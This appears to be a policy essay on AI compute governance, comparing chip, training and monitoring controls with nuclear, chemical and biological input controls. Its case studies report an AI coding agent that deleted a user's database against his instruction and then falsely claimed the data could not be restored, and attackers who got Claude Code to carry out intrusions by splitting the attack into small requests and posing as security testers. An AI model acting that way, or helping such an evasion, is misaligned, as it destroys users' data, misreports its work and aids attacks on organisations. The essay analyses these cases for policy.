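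The company running an AI companion app can read the conversations, look for signs of suicidal thoughts, check users' ages and withdraw a feature or a model. Regulators and courts can press it to do so, as they have with other products. A determined user could still download an open-weight model and run a companion at home, where the company has no control.

Criminals who use a hosted model are customers of a company that can close their accounts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators had split the attack into small technical requests and posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic spent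 ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected.

The attackers didn't need to train a model or buy advanced chips, and such work costs little. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, each working attack by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 cost only about $1,000. At the 2023 cloud price of $5.60 per chip-hour, that would rent one H100 for about a week. The 96-day training run calculated earlier would cost 390,000 times as much. According to seldon.report's *1 December 2026* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more recently solved AISI's hardest cyber challenge in just over five hours, for $50 in tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested models without their public safeguards, so a paying customer might meet refusals that the testers did not.

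A limit on training would help more here than in the first two cases because the ability is new. AISI had expected its challenge to remain unsolved for months. If nobody had trained a model this strong, no customer could have misused it.

AI agents can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then gave the false answer that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

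Whoever hosts the model can't easily recognise when an agent deletes a database by mistake, because deletion takes almost no compute and companies do it legitimately every day. The organisation using the agent knows more about what the agent should be allowed to access. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar separation in robotics, where a cloud or model company may shape what a machine can do while the effects on safety and jobs appear at the warehouse. A limit on training could prolong some of these mistakes by keeping organisations on today's error-prone agents when later ones might be more reliable, but it might also stop them from trusting agents with more important work.

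### What a cloud provider can check and a model's host can monitor

Cloud providers, which rent out chips, learn different things about their customers than companies that sell access to a model. A cloud provider knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues found that this is usually enough to recognise a large training run. It doesn't show whether a small job is writing advertisements or scam emails, but a company that hosts a model receives each request as readable text.

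Governments have aimed customer checks mostly at foreigners and large computing jobs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The export rule of November 2026 applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Someone who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model for fraud is far below that threshold.

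A regulator could instead require an identity check for every rental, as banks do for every account. The police would then at least have a name to start from, though providers would have to check students and small firms as well. Criminals can also use other people's accounts, in which case the check would identify the honest customer instead of the criminal. In early 2025 Microsoft named several members of a group that had found customers' login keys exposed online, used them to reach AI services on its cloud, and generated sexual images of celebrities.

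Cloud providers can do more when the customer is the company causing harm, because they can stop serving it. Amazon did this to the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler was offline for about a month. A provider could also shut down a companion app that ignored the law, but this would shut down everything else the company ran on that cloud. Checks that cover only who is renting chips, and how many, would not identify such an app.

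Monitoring by a model's host is more precise. Automated filters screen requests and answers, and investigators look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users. Anthropic also shared its findings with the authorities and other companies where it saw fit.

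This kind of monitoring usually starts to work only after the misuse has begun, as in the 2025 intrusions. It also requires a company to examine its customers' text, a serious invasion of privacy for the great majority who have done nothing wrong. A banned user can move to a less careful host or to a downloaded model. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open weights make it hard for a developer even to learn of incidents. Monitoring by the host therefore protects people best against abilities that only hosted models have, and in cyberattacks, open-weight models are about half a year behind hosted ones.

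The table gives a judgement of how far each lever could reduce each harm.

| | Abusive images made at home | Companion chatbot | Fraud or intrusion through a hosted model | Agent mistakes in organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Downloaded, on the user's computer | Usually hosted | Hosted | Usually hosted, sometimes downloaded |
| Compute for one case | One home graphics card | A small share of one server | From tens to about a thousand dollars' worth in tests | A small share of one server |
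| Chip supply | None | Very little | Little, through higher prices | Some, by reducing all agent use |
| Limits on training | None for existing models | Very little | Strong for new abilities, none for existing ones | Uncertain, could help or hurt |
| Cloud customer checks | None | Little, unless the cloud cuts off the company | Little, easily evaded with stolen accounts | None |
| Monitoring by the host | None | Strong | Strong, but often after the misuse begins | Partial, since intent is hard to see |
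| Withdrawal of the model | Very weak, since copies remain | Strong, but upsets attached users | Strong, until attackers change models | Strong, but disrupts dependent businesses |

The two upstream controls score well only for new abilities in fraud and intrusion. Most of the other high scores depend on a company still hosting the model on its own servers.

### What the incident records show

It would help to know how much harm comes from hosted models and how much from downloaded ones, but no published count seems to separate the two reliably. Biases in the available records would distort any estimate based on them.

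The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases mainly from the news. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Among unlisted companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X follow OpenAI.

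Hosted AI seems to dominate because all of these companies run products on their own servers, but the incident data may understate the role of downloaded models. *Whose Risks Count?* links each incident to the system's provider and deployer and leaves out whoever supplied a model inside it. It also warns that news coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. Journalists may therefore be less likely to report on an unknown criminal using a downloaded model.

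*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how cases are lost before they reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the report then has to be added to the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal English-speaking victim is likely to be recorded, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in another country may never be.

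Even a government can find it difficult to recognise AI's part in an attack. In late November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took online benefit services down after a cyberattack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister cited the attack's speed and nature in saying that AI tools had enabled it. Officials named neither a suspect nor a model, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attack used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

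Companies' own misuse reports cover only models whose use the company can monitor. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its reports because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that companies count more misuse when they spend more on detection, and that their counts include harms they prevented. A company that looks carefully for misuse may therefore report more of it than one that doesn't.

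The same problem affects reports of child abuse material. The American centre that collects them received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025. Bloomberg found that the great majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it was gathering to train models. Those reports give almost no information about how many images people generated with any kind of model.

Developers know far more about incidents than they publish. In September 2026, Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting such problems. Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The gap between six and tens of thousands supports the point in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that outsiders working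 from public databases lack the detail needed to find causes. It doesn't show that companies are hiding serious harm, because many of the incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial.

All the misuse that Anthropic's report describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case in which someone copied the abilities of a stronger model. None of the fraud or hacking involved Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos, perhaps partly because Fable 5 appeared only around June, near the end of the period. Still, the cases show that criminals can do a lot with models below the frontier, and a limit on the next training run would leave those models in place.

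The records therefore show that hosts have a good deal of misuse to find, but there could be much more misuse of downloaded models than they show. Matias and Zhang want everyone involved in bringing a model to its users to file reports, and they want filing to be cheaper. They observe that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common way of classifying them. It would be simple to add a question to every report about where the model was running.

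### Does large-scale harm need a lot of compute?

A single scam or image needs little compute, but the damage to society might depend on how many models are running. That number is growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each kind of chip runs agents, and estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

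The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power, which strengthens the case for putting conditions on new chips. If all the growth came from newly sold chips, they would make up 78% of the capacity to run agents after one year (1 − 1/4.6), compared with 62% of raw computing power (1 − 1/2.6). A rule on those chips would soon apply to most agents, though it would not by itself show which agents were doing harm.

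Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running continuously on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal group running 1,000 DeepSeek agents continuously would need roughly a two-millionth of that capacity, so there would still be more than enough for it if a government halved chip production.

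Scarcity would affect the group mainly through prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage would raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller ones. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of AISI's challenge to $500, which a ransomware gang could easily pay, but a school or charity might have to give up the better model. Chip limits are therefore a poor way to stop profitable crime, and the users with the least money would probably cut back first.

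Some crimes may not require the criminal to pay for computing. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. If such a worm ran its model on the computers it infected, it would use the victims' chips instead of the criminal's.

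Other harms do grow with the total number of tasks. If agents make a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 tasks, 4.6 times as many tasks will lead to 4.6 times as many serious mistakes, unless the agents improve or organisations supervise them better. The same applies to floods of automated messages and the replacement of workers. Limiting chip supply can reduce these harms, but it reduces useful work in the same proportion. It also wouldn't change where the agents operate. Matias and Zhang report that half of downloaded agent tools are designed for unconstrained environments, and argue that rules should consider an agent's autonomy, setting and access to tools, which a compute threshold can't capture.

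So far, growth in capacity has not produced an obvious rise in harm to individuals. Polls of American adults in June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share experiencing cyber incidents. But the polls were only three months apart, and a poll can miss a small rise or attacks on organisations. Britain's cyber security centre had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by November. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which organisations could fix with basic precautions.

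### Preventing the next model and protecting present victims

Supporters of compute governance have not claimed that it covers every harm from AI already in use. Sastry and colleagues say that other approaches are probably necessary for small-scale uses of compute that could pose major risks, such as specialised military AI. Their list of the approach's limits also includes narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They deliberately exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. Extending the rules to every home graphics card would catch more offenders but remove that protection.

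The best reply from supporters of controls on training is that the controls are meant to prevent the next, more dangerous model. Models released this year will still be in use next year, and some can never be withdrawn. Once a developer has published a model that can break into hospital computer systems, every later remedy has to allow for its continued availability. If controls on training succeeded, the people they protected would never know that they had been at risk. That is a good reason not to judge the policy by how much present harm it removes.

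A counterargument is that people being harmed now still have to rely on other law. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have little direct use in a system built mainly on legal liability. A victim of generated images needs a law that makes the conduct a crime and a platform that responds to requests. The mother in Florida relied on product liability law. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. None of this required chip controls, and a strict limit on training would not have helped her.

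The two aims usually don't conflict, because inspectors at a large data centre and police tracing an abusive image do different jobs under different laws. The counter-reply is strongest against a government that offers upstream control as a substitute for regulating companies and how AI is used. It is a weak objection to upstream control itself, because a law written to address current harms can't stop a developer from training a more dangerous model.

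But limits on frontier training could make some present harms worse. Larsen and Dean's cap and Barnett's plan would each free chips to run existing models. Both would slow the arrival of new dangers but make today's models cheaper and more available to companion apps and fraudsters as well as hospitals. A government that adopted either would have a reason to strengthen host monitoring and product law at the same time.

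## What nuclear, chemical and biological controls show

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop the spread of certain weapons by controlling their ingredients. The longest records concern uranium and plutonium, the chemicals in poison gas, and the microbes and DNA that could be used to make biological weapons. In each field, scientists published much of the basic knowledge, and ordinary industries came to depend on the same materials. These histories therefore show whether control of an input can last after knowledge and use have spread, as supporters of compute governance hope control of chips will.

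### Nuclear material and the inspectors who count it

Civilian nuclear power has spread much further than the production of weapons material. Most power reactors run on uranium that contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb. To make weapons material, a state needs either an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235, or a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. More than 400 power reactors operate in about 30 countries, but only ten states are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its own.

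Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how these checks, called safeguards, work. Each state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors then count containers, measure what is inside and leave cameras running between visits.

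The agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, to decide how much missing material matters. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that these figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Critics cited by Baker think a bomb could need only between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

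Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. If a state has tampered with a fraction f of a large number of containers, checking n of them will find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If nuclear material is missing from 10% of the containers in a store, 22 random checks give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting the loss, whether the store holds thousands of containers or hundreds of thousands. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material. The same arithmetic would apply to chips. If 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips had disappeared, about 230 random checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of noticing.

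These safeguards have a very good record at the facilities that states declare. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one. The failures involved secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret buildings, some of them next to ones the inspectors visited. The outside world learned how close only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the standard safeguards missed. The negotiators who designed those safeguards had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any hidden plant and that few states could build one.

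After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's basic inspection agreement and lets inspectors visit many more places and take samples there. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but calls it nearly untested. For 2021, the agency had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both agreements.

North Korea shows that inspectors can detect cheating without stopping it. Their first inspections found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. After years of diplomacy, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

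### Suppliers, smugglers and a refusal to admit inspectors

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members agree on lists of sensitive goods, license exports under their own laws and tell one another when they refuse a sale. The group has no inspectors and cannot punish a member.

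Pressure on suppliers had some effect. In 1978, France gave in to American objections and stopped helping Pakistan build a plant to extract plutonium. But Pakistan was already working on enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the European enrichment industry, had brought home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines used for enrichment. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies.

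Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian workshop, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. The network had been able to operate for well over a decade because many engineering firms can make a centrifuge part without knowing what it is for. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) on the suppliers' lists.

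Nobody could assemble one of ASML's most advanced machines in this way, so a secret chip factory is much less likely than a secret centrifuge plant. A smuggled chip, however, provides computing power as soon as someone installs it, whereas centrifuge parts are useless until thousands of machines run together reliably, which Libya never achieved.

Nuclear safeguards now cover most of the world. The IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Iran is the most serious exception. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and could not tell whether the material was still outside the agency's control.

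Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors back into those sites, or into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the war that began in February 2026 damaged nuclear facilities again. Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

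Barnett counts a state's refusal of inspections as a reversible way to lose control of AI. By November 2026, Iran had refused inspections for 17 months, and in that time nobody outside the country could check what had happened to its enriched uranium. A government that planned to enforce chip limits by bombing data centres would also risk losing access for its inspectors.

### Chemicals with ordinary uses

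The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the relevant chemicals into three schedules, largely by how much civilian industry needs them. Controls are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

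The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks members' declarations and, in a normal year, inspects around 240 of several thousand industrial sites. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

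The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success has been the destruction of finished weapons. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of these, from its own stockpile, in July 2023. Syria is the clearest failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But OPCW investigators later found that its forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine. The Assad government fell in December 2024, and inspectors have since been looking for what it kept.

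Chlorine shows the limits of controlling chemicals by list. It is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because it is widely used to disinfect drinking water and make plastics. The convention bans its use as a weapon but can't keep it scarce.

In 1984, United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients openly from Western companies, and a Dutch court later imprisoned one trader, Frans van Anraat, for supplying more than a thousand tonnes. In 1985, Australia invited other exporters to coordinate their export controls. The resulting Australia Group, now 42 countries and the European Union, maintains common lists of the chemicals, equipment and microbes to be controlled. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer.

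The Australia Group made it harder to buy materials for chemical weapons from its members, but China and Russia remain outside it. A determined buyer may also need much less than an army does. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground. It had bought its supplies through companies it controlled.

Controls on chemical weapons have lasted better than one would expect given that the ingredients never became scarce. This is because most armies had decided that poison gas was of little use against protected troops, and their governments were willing to destroy it.

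### Microbes and mail-order DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. A working group that members set up in 2022 is considering verification again.

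Smallpox is the best case of physical control. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects. But in 2014 an American government scientist found forgotten vials in a storage room. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, using DNA they ordered from a company. Securing stored samples does not stop someone who can buy the genetic material.

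National rules restrict who may handle listed dangerous microbes. American laboratories that hold them must register, and the FBI vets their staff. The rules became much stricter after anthrax spores posted to politicians and journalists killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, so the culprit may have been someone authorised to handle the bacteria.

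Many governments now want companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their orders and customers. Since 2009, a group of leading suppliers has voluntarily compared orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checked customers' identities. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that do this. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement with stronger enforcement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain's voluntary guidance and an international technical standard both appeared in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

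Two tests have found gaps in how suppliers screen orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with the FBI's approval, disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The fix took months of quiet cooperation among companies, which would have been harder with hundreds of suppliers.

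DNA suppliers have an advantage over cloud companies because they can read what a customer has ordered, while a cloud provider normally can't tell what a rented chip is doing. But DNA suppliers are losing some of their control because laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site, much as home graphics cards let people run AI models without a cloud account.

### Five conditions for lasting control

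These cases suggest that control of an input lasts longest when the input is scarce, comes from few suppliers, leaves physical traces and has modest civilian demand, and when the great powers all want to restrict it. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Condition | Weapons-grade nuclear material | Weapons chemicals | Microbes and DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
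| Few suppliers | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Physical traceability | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Modest civilian demand | Strong | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Shared interest among great powers | Strong | Fairly strong | Partial | Weak so far |

AI chips are scarce in that buyers queue for them and nobody can make the best ones secretly, but millions are already in use and sales are growing fast. Uranium ore is also common, but bomb-grade uranium is scarce because uranium is hard to enrich. Controls on training would work similarly if they focused on very large clusters.

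Chips have fewer suppliers than any of the older inputs. They are easier to trace in some ways and harder in others. Inspectors can count chips exactly and identify each by its serial number, whereas at a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. But Sastry and colleagues point out that chips emit no radiation for detectors at ports to find. Enrichment also scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect long afterwards, while a training run leaves no comparable trace.

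Wide civilian demand is the biggest disadvantage of chips as a target for controls, compared with enriched uranium. Most companies have no use for enriched uranium, so inspections affect few people outside the nuclear industry. Chips are commercially useful to nearly every business that uses AI, so limits on them would affect far more people. The nearest precedent is chlorine, and no government has tried to make it scarce.

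The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little during the Cold War, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and they could restrict others while keeping their own. A limit on frontier training would have to bind the two leading powers, and for now the United States is using chip export controls against China. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a common interest can make up for poor control of inputs. However, countries agreed to it after most armies had lost interest in gas, and all the great powers still want AI.

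### Where uranium and AI part company

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both require an expensive facility and a measurable input, and both can produce something useful or dangerous. They note that the parallel is loose, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The chip processes data and can then be reused to train another model.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fixed by physics. Better centrifuges have made enrichment faster and easier to hide, but they haven't reduced that amount. The computing power needed for a given AI capability, however, keeps falling. If it falls 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI considers most likely, a regulator's "significant quantity" of chips would have to shrink a thousandfold in three years, equivalent to cutting the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium from 25 kg to 25 grams.

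Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators have done best where harm travels through known flows of material or energy, because a new invention does not change the chemistry of a pollutant. Inspectors could track chips as a flow of material, but the danger from AI depends increasingly on what developers have learned to do with them.

Nuclear weapons and AI models differ most in how easily they can be copied once made. A state that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium, and if it steals enough for one bomb, it can't copy that uranium to make another. Anyone who copies a trained model gets it without paying for any of the training. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

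Biology offers a closer comparison for open-weight models. A few bacteria in a vial can grow into as many as someone wants, so laboratory controls have to prevent the first escape. After an escape, a society depends on vaccines, surveillance and treatment. Defenders are in much the same position once a model's weights are public, which favours the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The nuclear comparison remains useful for models that don't exist yet or that developers keep secure.

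### Could inspectors verify an AI treaty?

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about treaties on very large training runs. Under the proposal Baker considers, data-centre chips would keep a tamper-evident record of their activity, and inspectors would check the chips and the records. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent. Baker argues that governments overcame problems at least as hard in nuclear arms control, but that they would need to prepare for an AI treaty.

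Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can check each other's arsenals without revealing how their weapons are designed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. A similar method for AI would let an inspector confirm that a training run stayed within the rules without reading the developer's code. Engineers have not yet developed one that rival governments would trust.

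Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same or less. The number of chips has grown enormously since then, but if inspectors sampled chips at random, the cost would depend more on the number of sites.

Baker's most practical lesson is that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weak one. The first safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments at the time would not have tolerated surprise inspections. When the Iraqi programme came to light, the IAEA could quickly adopt new methods that its existing agreements allowed, but new powers that needed approval from each country's parliament took years. This supports starting with modest reporting rules for large clusters and writing them so that officials can extend them without a new treaty.

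*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical, because nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, and AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm. The lack of such a test is a serious problem for a treaty that limits models' capabilities, but it matters less for one that limits how many chips can train a model, because inspectors can count chips.

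Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model wouldn't work for AI, because AI covers a much broader and less clearly defined range of technologies. Failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s give this view some support. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, so only close inspection could have told repair craft from weapons, and the United States feared that inspectors would learn about its other military systems. A data centre may likewise serve an army, a bank and a chatbot at once. Inspecting the hardware, as Baker proposes, avoids part of this difficulty, but only if the chips' records reveal nothing else of value.

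### The Baruch Plan and misplaced confidence in a lead

The most ambitious attempt at input control was never put into effect. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy from the mine onwards, after which the United States would give up its bombs. His plan drew on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on Soviet cooperation, and on openness more than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

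Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. The order of the steps was also unfair, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, when the United States could still have withdrawn and kept its bombs. A treaty that required China to disclose all its chips before the United States accepted any limits would face the same objection.

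American officials were also too sure of their lead. They had secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction methods to use its poor ores. An agreement seemed less urgent because they believed their rival lacked an essential input. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, using uranium from Eastern Europe as well as its own mines. American officials who expect chip controls to hold China back for many years could make the same mistake.

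Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one episode, and list differences between AI and nuclear weapons that mostly make AI harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, the technology already has great economic value, and no disaster like Hiroshima has shown everyone the danger. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more, but there is no foreseeable point at which better AI would stop being an advantage. On the other hand, they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had more compatible economic systems than in 1946, which would make control easier.

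They also found that radical proposals can win serious support, even from hard-headed officials, when a technology looks dangerous enough. Nuclear inspections improved most after Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon, which frightened governments into action. Sastry and colleagues want AI safeguards in place earlier, before model weights are so widely available that controls on computing power no longer work.
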